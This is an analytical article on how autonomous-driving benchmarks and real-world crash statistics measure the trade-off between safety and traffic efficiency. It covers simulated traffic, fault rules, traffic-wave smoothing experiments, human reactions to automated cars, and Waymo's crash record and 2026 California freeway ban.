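Two hypothetical policies, Patient and Hasty, behave identically except at traffic lights. In 10% of scenes, a light turns red just after the reference driver has gone through. Patient stops, making 60% of the reference driver's progress and getting full marks on every other measure. Hasty drives through the red light without hitting anyone. Both get full marks in the other 90% of scenes.

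| Benchmark | Patient | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, original | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| nuPlan | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| NAVSIM, current (first stage) | 0.988 | 0.900 |

Hasty does better on the first two benchmarks and clearly worse on the third. The policies differ by about one point on nuPlan, more than many leads that researchers report as a new best result. A nuPlan ranking could therefore depend partly on which policies run red lights.

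### The other cars change the result too

Fu and colleagues trained one policy among IDM drivers and another among replayed recordings, then tested each in both kinds of traffic.

| Trained among | Collisions in IDM traffic (%) | Collisions in replayed traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IDM drivers | 6.5 | 25.2 |
| Replayed recordings | 4.9 | 8.7 |

The policy trained among IDM drivers collided almost four times as often when the other cars did not react to it. Fu and colleagues believe training gave the policy little incentive to learn to avoid collisions, because IDM drivers stop for it.

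IDM traffic makes assertive policies look safer than they are, and replayed traffic makes them look more dangerous (see the previous section). At junctions, though, IDM traffic can also make an assertive policy look more dangerous, because an IDM driver reacts only to what is ahead on its own path and may drive on where a person would let the ego vehicle go first. Replayed traffic can also lower the score of a slow, cautious car, unless the benchmark excludes collisions from behind.

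In learned traffic, a neural network trained on recorded driving controls the other cars, which is meant to make them behave more like human drivers. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) put such a network into nuPlan and tested the same planners in both kinds of traffic. These are the planners' scores on difficult scenes.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rules) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
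| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rule-based planners outperform the learned ones when simulated traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but both learned planners do better when a learned model controls the traffic. In IDM traffic, the rule-based planners even outperform a replay of the human driver's recorded driving. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed uses the IDM itself, so IDM traffic may suit it unusually well.

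Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic gives a fairer test, and their simulated cars do match recorded traffic better on several measures, including time to collision. But learned traffic is also biased toward planners that stay close to what the human driver did. The simulated cars imitate recorded human driving, as the two learned planners do, and the network controls only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle, while the rest replay their recordings. This bias probably explains part of the replay's high score. Wu and colleagues, the developers of TerraZero, add that in most learned traffic models the other cars react little to the ego vehicle, or react less and less as a simulation goes on. As a result, a policy that forces its way in may look more dangerous than it would be among human drivers.

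Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that their two-stage score explains 80% of the variation in nuPlan's scores, against 70% for the best single-stage version. This agreement between two simulations doesn't show which one models traffic correctly, and the researchers don't claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

### Who is at fault?

In Waymax, any overlap between the outlines of two road users counts as a collision, whoever caused it. Even the recorded human drives "collide" in about 0.6% of scenes, because of errors in the measured positions. Most other benchmarks count only collisions that the ego vehicle causes, and decide this from the type of contact. *nuReasoning* (2026) sets out typical rules:

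| Contact | Ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle has stopped | No |
| Ego vehicle hits something stationary | Yes |
| Front of the ego vehicle hits a moving road user | Yes |
| Another road user hits it from behind | No |
| Contact from the side | Only if the ego vehicle is off the road or across several lanes |

A policy's collision rate can depend heavily on whether all collisions count or only those it caused. Gigaflow's policy collided in 0.42% of Waymax scenes, but the researchers considered it at fault in only 0.01%.

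Rules that assign fault by the type of contact are easy to compute but miss some dangerous driving. If the ego vehicle cuts in just ahead of a faster car and straightens up before that car hits it, the contact is from behind, so the ego vehicle is not at fault under these rules, although most people would blame it. It is also not at fault if it brakes hard for no reason and is hit, even if it has stopped in the middle of a junction.

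*NAVSIM* gives evidence that such rules affect which designs score well. A policy that could see only ahead scored 83.8, while policies with cameras all around the car scored 83.4 and 84.0. A car needs to see behind it to change lanes safely on a real highway, but the researchers suspect that a rear view adds little to the score because the benchmark excuses collisions from behind.

### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

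Because collisions are rare, benchmarks also count near misses. nuPlan gives full marks for a time to collision above 0.95 seconds, according to *ASSCG* (2026). But at a high closing speed, a car can pass this test when it is already too late to brake. The test also excludes cars approaching from behind, so a lane change that forces the driver behind to brake hard may not lower the score.

Test results also depend on the simulated drivers. Peng and colleagues found that IDM traffic produces longer times to collision than real traffic does. A policy tested among IDM drivers will therefore tend to have fewer near misses than it would among human drivers.

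Another common measure, post-encroachment time, applies to vehicles whose paths cross. It is the time between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it. If the ego vehicle turns left and clears the patch one second before an oncoming car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is one second. Unlike time to collision, this measure doesn't assume that the vehicles will hold their speed. But if the oncoming driver makes an emergency stop and enters the patch four seconds after the ego vehicle leaves it, the post-encroachment time is four seconds, and the encounter looks safer than the first. The measure is also undefined when one car tailgates another in the same lane, because their paths don't cross.

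Neither measure alone gives a crash rate. To estimate crashes from near misses, researchers need to know how many near misses occur per crash, and that ratio depends on the driver. A computer that reacts in a tenth of a second might avoid crashing in many close encounters where a distracted person would crash. It might also crash with no near miss beforehand, for example because it failed to detect an obstacle.

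### How much driving is enough?

Suppose a policy completes 1,000 independent episodes of 200 metres without a collision. If its true collision rate per episode is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5% when $p$ is above 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates worse than one collision per 334 episodes, or per 67 km, so a policy that passes could still crash far more often than a human driver.

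As a rule of thumb, $n$ episodes without a collision rule out collision rates above about $3/n$ per episode. The average American drives 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so ruling out a worse rate takes about 2.5 million km without a crash, or 12 million such episodes. Gigaflow can simulate that distance in about 20 minutes. But the result applies only to the simulated roads and drivers, and more simulated driving doesn't make them more realistic.

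Comparing two policies also takes more scenes than many benchmarks have. If one policy collides in 1% of scenes and another in 0.5%, a test needs about 4,700 independent scenes per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The nuPlan test that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used has 1,118. Running both policies on the same scenes reduces the number needed, but scenes cut from the same recording are not fully independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the scene count.

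The main obstacle to demonstrating safety on real roads is the distance required. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The lower figure is based on how far a fleet must drive without a death to rule out a rate worse than that of human drivers, which is 300 million miles if people cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If the fleet's death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need to drive about 14 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower at all.

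RAND concluded that the fleets of 2016 would need decades or even centuries to drive enough miles to demonstrate their safety, so developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling their cars. Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles. But developers change their software often, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

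### What researchers should report

Researchers can run each policy at several levels of caution and compare the resulting curves of safety against efficiency, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer did. This shows whether a policy improved the trade-off or only gained on one measure by losing on the other, which a single score cannot show.

The individual measures should appear next to the score. Readers can't reconstruct the score from their averages, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns for NAVSIM. Suppose a policy causes a collision in one of two scenes and leaves the road in one, with full marks otherwise. The collision and off-road gates then each average 0.5. The overall score is 0.5 if both failures happened in the same scene, but 0 if they happened in different scenes. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the share of scenes in which every core measure is above 0.5. On difficult scenes in learned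 traffic, that share is 67% for PlanTF and 65% for Diffusion-Planner, although Diffusion-Planner has the higher score.

A report should give the numbers of total and at-fault collisions, the impact speeds, and the collision rates per kilometre and per trip. It should also show how often the policy made other drivers brake hard, which none of the scores above include. Results in at least two kinds of traffic would show how much the policy depends on the simulated drivers' behaviour.

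Scores also vary between training runs of the same policy, which matters when comparing policies. When Jaeger and colleagues trained an older method five times with its original settings, its CARLA score averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 14. In *NAVSIM*, three training runs of one policy scored between 83.3 and 84.4, a wider range than the gaps between most of the sensor-based policies in the comparison.

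A score is hard to interpret without knowing the exact version of the test. *DriveFuture* separately reports its NAVSIM results from before and after a correction to the human-violation filter because they are not comparable. Cao and colleagues discourage researchers from applying the current scoring formula to the old scenes without the second stage, yet *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* still used that shortened test in November 2026. The second stage tests whether a policy can recover from a small mistake, so a policy can do well on the shortened test without having to do so.

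## Does a cautious car help or harm the traffic around it?

Benchmark scores such as nuPlan's measure the ego vehicle's progress and leave out any delay to the cars behind it, so they don't show whether a policy's caution helps those drivers or holds them up. Caution can do either. A larger gap means fewer cars fit in the lane, but it also gives the car room to absorb a change of speed that it would otherwise pass on to the driver behind.

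### How a disturbance grows or fades

Imagine a line of cars in one lane, each of which adjusts its speed to the gap ahead by a rule simpler than the IDM:

$$\dot v = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{g-g_0}{T} - v\right).$$

The gap $g$, standstill distance $g_0$ and time gap $T$ are as in the IDM, and $\tau$ is roughly the time the driver needs to adjust. If the leader speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm, the follower does the same. The size of the follower's speed swings, relative to the leader's, is the gain

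$$G(\omega) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 - T\tau\omega^2)^2 + T^2\omega^2}},$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the period of the rhythm. A line of cars is string stable if the gain never exceeds 1, so that no disturbance grows from car to car. Under this rule, that requires $T \ge 2\tau$.

If drivers take 1 second to adjust and keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a swing in speed that repeats every 15 seconds grows by 3.3% from each car to the next. No single driver would notice this, but a swing of 1 m/s grows to 2.2 m/s after 24 cars and to 10 m/s after 72, enough to bring slow traffic to a halt. A car with the same reactions and a 6-second gap passes on only 40% of the swing, so one such car in every 25 would cancel the growth. It would also raise the average time gap from 1.5 to 1.68 seconds, which in dense traffic reduces the flow by about 11%.

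Faster reactions can stabilise traffic with smaller gaps between cars. A car that adjusts in 0.4 seconds is string stable at a gap of 0.8 seconds. Automated cars could in principle react that fast, but adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, has not delivered this benefit so far. *Integrated Framework of Vehicle Dynamics, Instabilities, Energy Models, and Sparse Flow Smoothing* (2021) cites three experimental studies of several commercial systems, which found that all of them contributed to phantom jams, the stop-and-go waves that form without an accident or a lane closure.

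### When changing lanes slows everyone else

Lane changes often trigger such waves. A "normal" IDM driver keeps a 47-metre gap at 30 m/s. If a five-metre car moves into the middle of that gap, it leaves 21 metres in front and behind. Once both drivers have restored their usual gap, the one behind has dropped back 52 metres, or 1.7 seconds, and in a full lane everyone farther back has too.

When a car changes lanes, it takes space from the lane it enters and frees the same amount in the lane it leaves. The driver behind it in the new lane brakes at once, but drivers in the old lane close the gap slowly, so the road carries less traffic in the meantime. A car that keeps switching between two equally full lanes may gain a few places and start a braking wave each time. If a car moves into a gap at least 99 metres long, nobody has to brake, and moving out from behind a slow truck may let the cars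 behind speed up too.

Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges*, simulated automated cars that stay in their lane while human drivers merge in front of them. Some reacted only once the merging car had crossed the lane line, and others as soon as it began to move over. The cars that reacted early had a lower crash risk, and fewer human drivers had to abandon a lane change. The harm from late reactions became prominent when more than 10% of cars were automated. The paper also cites evidence that cruise control with a time gap of 1.2 seconds or more may encourage more drivers to cut in, so a cautious gap can cause lane changes that disturb traffic.

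### One steady car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether one car could remove a stop-and-go wave. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around and asked the drivers to follow the car ahead as they would in rush-hour traffic, catching up whenever a gap opened. Waves appeared in every run, even though nothing blocked the road. One car then switched to driving at about the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap in front of it grow when the car ahead sped up and shrink when that car slowed down.

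In run A, a computer held a speed that the researchers chose. In run B, a trained human driver did the same. In run C, a computer estimated the right speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares the first period that had waves to the best period under control.

| Run | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Flow (cars per hour) |
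|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

These figures are measurements, and devices in the cars recorded the fuel use. Driving became smoother and more economical in all three runs. The evidence on traffic flow is weaker. Flow fell by 2.5% in run C, and the highest flow in run A, 2,133 cars per hour, came after the researchers had switched the controller off. When they returned to the best speed setting later in that run, flow was 1,938 cars per hour, compared with 2,085 earlier. The controller probably didn't cause all of this variation.

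Run A also shows that the controlled car helped by matching the speed of the traffic, not by driving slowly. At 6.5 m/s it reduced the wave, but the flow was 1,780 cars per hour, slightly less than with no control. At 7.5 m/s it matched the traffic almost exactly, and the wave nearly vanished. At 8 m/s it was too fast and had to brake, and the wave came back.

Smoothing traffic is easier on a ring than on a freeway because the controlled car follows the same traffic it has just smoothed, and no other car can cut into the gap it leaves.

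### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022 a research consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24, a four-lane commuter route into Nashville. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) describes how 100 ordinary cars with modified cruise control drove 36,616 km in morning congestion over five days, with human drivers steering. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), a central planner sent each car a target speed, and software in the car converted that speed into acceleration. Some of that software was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and some used explicit formulas or planned ahead with a model.

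Although the fleet was large for an experiment, Nice and colleagues estimate that it made up only 2.0% to 2.7% of the traffic on the last day, with no more than 58 cars controlling their speed in the inbound lanes at once. Their paper evaluates the equipment, not the effect on traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers and reports that they helped smooth traffic flow.

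A detailed measurement from the same week concerns a single car whose controller was not learned. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed it through one stop-and-go wave, using 276 roadside cameras that track every vehicle. The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of it and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, a reduction of 52%. When the comparison included cars up to 1,000 metres behind, the reduction was 22%, and at 1,400 metres the variance was 5% higher than ahead. (The paper's introduction says that the variance halved over 1.4 km behind the car, but its own table contradicts this.)

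A traffic wave can weaken on its own, so comparing traffic ahead of and behind the controlled car doesn't prove that the car weakened it. In a lane without the car, the wave continued through the whole stretch, which makes it more likely that the car was responsible. But the evidence comes from one car and one wave, and the result is about steadiness, so it doesn't show that more vehicles got through.

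Researchers calculate fuel savings on the freeway rather than measure them. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the project, which aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%, relies on models that convert each car's movements into fuel use. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of recorded traffic from the same road to generate more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories for an emissions model. The study estimates what smoothing these real waves could save, rather than reporting savings from an actual fleet. In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the mathematician Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, said that such vehicles "will not eliminate congestion" but would make the ride steadier and save fuel.

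### Rewarding a policy for everyone's driving

The highway policies in earlier sections mostly earn reward for their own speed. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained one for Interstate 24 with a reward that also covers the cars behind:

$$r = -0.06\,\bar E - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.6\,I - 0.005\,\frac{g}{v}.$$

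$\bar E$ is the average rate of fuel use of the automated car and the 24 simulated human-driven cars behind it, so the automated car's own fuel use has a weight of only one twenty-fifth. The second term penalises acceleration $a$. $I$ is 1 if the gap is outside set limits and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages long time gaps, but it doesn't apply at very short gaps and very low speeds. A 4-second gap carries the same penalty as accelerating at 1 m/s².

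The policy observes the speed of the car in front and the distance to it, and receives target speeds for points up to 1 km ahead, based on traffic data about three minutes old. If the time to collision falls below 6 seconds, a safety filter brakes as hard as the controller is allowed to. The time to collision is calculated using a value slightly higher than the car's own speed. If the gap exceeds both 120 metres and 6 seconds, another rule makes the car speed up.

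All the results come from simulations where the first car repeats a recorded drive and the simulated human drivers behind it follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). With 4% of cars automated, fuel savings exceeded 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves. With 10%, most of the waves disappeared. But throughput fell because the automated cars left larger gaps, and Lichtlé and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between energy savings and throughput. When they let simulated drivers change lanes into the gaps, throughput recovered somewhat and the smoothing weakened. The loss of throughput follows from the reward, which has terms for fuel and comfort but none for the number of cars that pass.

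A car that smooths a traffic wave delays its passenger modestly. Suppose the traffic ahead alternates between 10 m/s and 2 m/s every 30 seconds. To hold a steady 6 m/s, the ego vehicle must let the gap to the car ahead grow by 120 metres and then shrink again. This puts it at most 20 seconds behind where it would have been, plus perhaps 2 seconds for each driver who cuts in. A policy rewarded only for its own speed would close the gap every time, gaining those seconds but passing the wave on. Smoothing mostly benefits the people behind, so a company that competes on travel time has little reason to do it.

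Some researchers have tried to make the car help the drivers around it. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) includes what it calls altruism in the objective of a learned controller. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes that connected cars respond to the traffic behind them as well as ahead, and argues that the drivers behind would then be less likely to overtake.

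### When caution uses up the road

The effect of a larger gap on capacity depends on how many cars keep it. Suppose human drivers keep a 1.5-second gap at 25 m/s, and each car takes up another 7 metres, including its standstill distance. The table shows how many cars per hour one lane can carry if the automated cars keep a shorter or longer gap than people do.

| Share of automated cars | Automated cars keep 1 second | Automated cars keep 3 seconds |
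|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,020 | 2,020 |
| 4% | 2,050 | 1,960 |
| 10% | 2,080 | 1,870 |
| 40% | 2,280 | 1,510 |
| 100% | 2,810 | 1,100 |

If 1,500 cars arrive per hour, the 3-second gaps cause no delay until the share of automated cars passes 40%. If 1,900 arrive, a 4% share still causes no delay, but at 10% a queue grows by about 30 cars an hour, and at 40% by about 390. Caution that nobody would notice in a pilot fleet could therefore cause jams once cautious automated cars are common. A strict safety rule has the same effect, since the braking rate assumed in RSS can by itself halve a lane's capacity.

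The effect of a large gap also depends on where the car leaves it. Upstream of a bottleneck, such as a busy on-ramp, cars are queueing anyway, so the gap only moves part of the queue farther back. A car there can open a gap of 120 metres to absorb a stop-and-go wave without delaying anyone's arrival, as long as it closes the gap by the time it reaches the bottleneck. If it is still 20 seconds behind the car ahead when it gets there, the bottleneck stays empty for long enough that about ten cars could have passed through. The best policy for traffic would leave plenty of room in the queue and follow closely at the front, which a policy with a fixed time gap cannot do.

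### Why simulations disagree

*Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) notes that field tests with a few cars may not generalise to whole traffic streams, so most studies of flow rely on analysis or simulation. Their results vary widely. *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres, 2019) reports "radically improved" road capacity, while Lichtlé and colleagues found lower throughput.

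Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers assume. In the table above, whether the effect is positive or negative depends entirely on the automated cars' time gap. Zhao and colleagues also let the cars coordinate, whereas Lichtlé and colleagues' cars do not communicate directly. In *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020), controlled cars 500 metres apart removed close to 80% of the delay when the controller had data on the state of the whole road, and about 72% when it relied on the connected cars as sensors. In a single lane with 50 cars per kilometre, that spacing would mean that 4% of the cars were controlled. The distance between controlled cars was the main factor in that study, and larger distances gave worse results.

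The simulated human drivers matter just as much. Lichtlé and colleagues chose IDM settings that make traffic unstable below 18 m/s, so waves grow unless something stops them. Real traffic also forms such waves, but how fast they grow in the simulation affects how much fuel a smoothing policy can save. According to *Integrated Framework of Vehicle Dynamics*, the popular traffic simulator SUMO does not directly produce stop-and-go waves. A study that used it unmodified would therefore find little to smooth. Jin (2025), in *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety*, writes that current car-following models often reproduce human driving poorly. Few of them account for people driving differently around automated cars.

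### How people respond to automated cars

Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, looked for such differences in recordings from Waymo's and Lyft's test fleets. They found about 2,600 encounters at intersections with a stop sign on every approach, where drivers have to work out who goes first. The table gives the average post-encroachment time, which is the time in seconds between the first vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the second reaching it.

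| Second vehicle | Waymo, crossing | Waymo, merging | Lyft, crossing | Lyft, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human after human | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Automated after human | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |
| Human after automated | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |

The automated cars left larger margins than people did, by about 1 second for Waymo and 2.5 seconds for Lyft. At a busy intersection, these longer gaps let fewer cars through. People partly offset this by going sooner after an automated car than after a human driver.

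People also needed to brake harder to avoid a collision when an automated car went first. The peak braking required averaged 0.69 to 0.89 m/s², compared with 0.53 to 0.61 m/s² when another human went first. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers could not tell whether the automated car would yield, so they slowed down late. They may instead have chosen to follow more closely. Both ranges are far below the 4 m/s² that Sunberg and Kochenderfer count as unsafe, so the data show no serious danger on average.

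It is less clear that people respond more consistently to automated cars. The time they left after an automated car varied less in all four comparisons. In Waymo merges, for example, the standard deviation fell from 1.88 to 0.97 seconds. But the braking they needed was no more uniform in three of the four, and their acceleration after a Lyft car varied more. Rahmani and colleagues caution against generalizing across makers. Human drivers went ahead of Lyft's more hesitant cars more often than Waymo's, as the merging game would suggest, and Lyft's cars then had to brake harder.

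Evidence from car-following supports the same conclusion but is disputed. Rahmani and colleagues cite several studies in which people kept shorter gaps and changed speed less when following automated cars. If this effect is real, the shorter gaps would offset some of the capacity lost to cautious cars. According to another study they cite, differences between drivers and biases in the recordings might explain the result.

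Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, used overhead cameras to study left turns at four intersections with traffic lights in Washington, D.C. The 28 automated vehicles slowed earlier and more smoothly near pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers did. They also left larger time gaps when leaving the intersection, which lets fewer cars through on each green light. The first driver behind an automated car damped changes in acceleration slightly less well than the first driver behind a human. Elayan and Kontar suggest that abrupt braking by the automated cars may be one reason, although this seems inconsistent with their finding that those cars braked more smoothly.

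Smooth driving did not always reassure pedestrians. In nine cases, a pedestrian slowed down in front of a turning automated vehicle and then sped up again, sometimes even though the vehicle had made no sudden movement. Human drivers often slowed visibly before the crossing, which pedestrians may have taken as a signal that they could go. Driving with few speed changes is good for the cars behind, but it removes that signal.

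Elayan and Kontar then found that automated vehicles near a pedestrian or cyclist met targets for safety, interaction and traffic performance all at once in only 1.63% of the moments counted. The figure depends on strict thresholds, including a post-encroachment time above 5 seconds together with an exit gap below 4 seconds, and the paper gives no matching figure for human drivers, who might do no better. The automated vehicles met the traffic performance target least often. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026), which maps the same three goals from recorded driving, also found that automated vehicles rarely came close to the best available balance, but it found the most room for improvement in interaction with other road users.

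## How do robotaxis on public roads strike the balance?

At stop signs, Waymo's test cars left longer gaps than human drivers did. Its driverless taxis also crash less. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

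| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In total, that is 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because even this distance is too short for a statistically meaningful comparison.

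### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's crash data come from reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and official estimates of distance driven. Several of Waymo's choices are meant to make the two sets of figures comparable.

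Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Comparing a robotaxi with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as an equally good human driver. Waymo also excludes freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate by nearly half because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that last correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

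For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, read the written reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

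The two methods differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars spend much of their time. That weighting is reasonable, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of all the crashes Waymo expects from human drivers. With the IIHS rate for that city, corrected for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would still be about 71%, compared with 82% under Waymo's benchmark.

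### Which crashes become rarer

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, introduced a division of Waymo's crashes into 11 types. The company's latest figures for injury crashes include these:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
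| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Follow-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Intersection crashes account for almost half of the 841 crashes avoided. Sideswipes, the crash type closest to a failed lane change, are also much rarer, though the data come from city streets, not freeways.

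Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A cautious car might cause them by braking when the driver behind sees no reason to. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than into human-driven ones. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error runs from 65% fewer to 3% more. This small sample therefore gives no sign that Waymo's caution gets its cars hit more often than human-driven ones.

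An automated car can be at fault even when it is hit from behind. Across all the companies in the IIHS study, the automated car was the one behind in about 6% of reportable rear-end crashes, but the researchers judged it the likely main contributor in 13%. The fault rules in most simulated benchmarks would not have blamed the automated car for the crashes that make up the difference.

### What the crash rates leave out

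The benchmark averages over human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe". In its own research, Waymo also uses a stricter reference, a simulated driver who is sober and watching the hazard. However, there are no mileage records for such drivers, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis driving without passengers, since 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison involved an empty car. This cannot explain most of the advantage, because airbag deployments do not depend on passengers and have fallen by the same 82%. Empty driving also adds traffic. At current rates, robotaxis could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased, but any robotaxi mile that replaces a walk or a train ride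 adds risk.

In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo and could not compare it with other companies. Those competitors could trade some safety for speed without the public being able to measure it.

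Crash statistics leave out delay, their largest omission for judging the balance between safety and efficiency. They count a Waymo that stops in the road only if something hits it. Because police records do not list untouched vehicles, the comparison also would leave out a crash in which a robotaxi stopped abruptly and the driver behind swerved into a third car without anything touching the robotaxi.

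Evidence about obstruction consists mostly of anecdotes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police. These reports don't show how often blockages happen, but even a low rate could cause trouble. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so if one ride in 10,000 blocked a lane, there would be more than 50 blockages a week.

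### Off the freeway

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, and the state banned the freeway service a year later. Two incidents led to the ban, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

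On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless freeway operations, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which are outside the DMV's authority. It kept operating on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May because of construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It gradually resumed service from late July, but the DMV found that its cars kept entering closures despite the corrective measures. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of mid-November the DMV had given no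 timeline.

Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated". The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the risk was low. If 15 cars had entered closures, where people work on foot, without hitting anything, the probability of a collision per incursion could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). Waymo's strong crash record doesn't establish that the risk was low either, because it excludes freeways.

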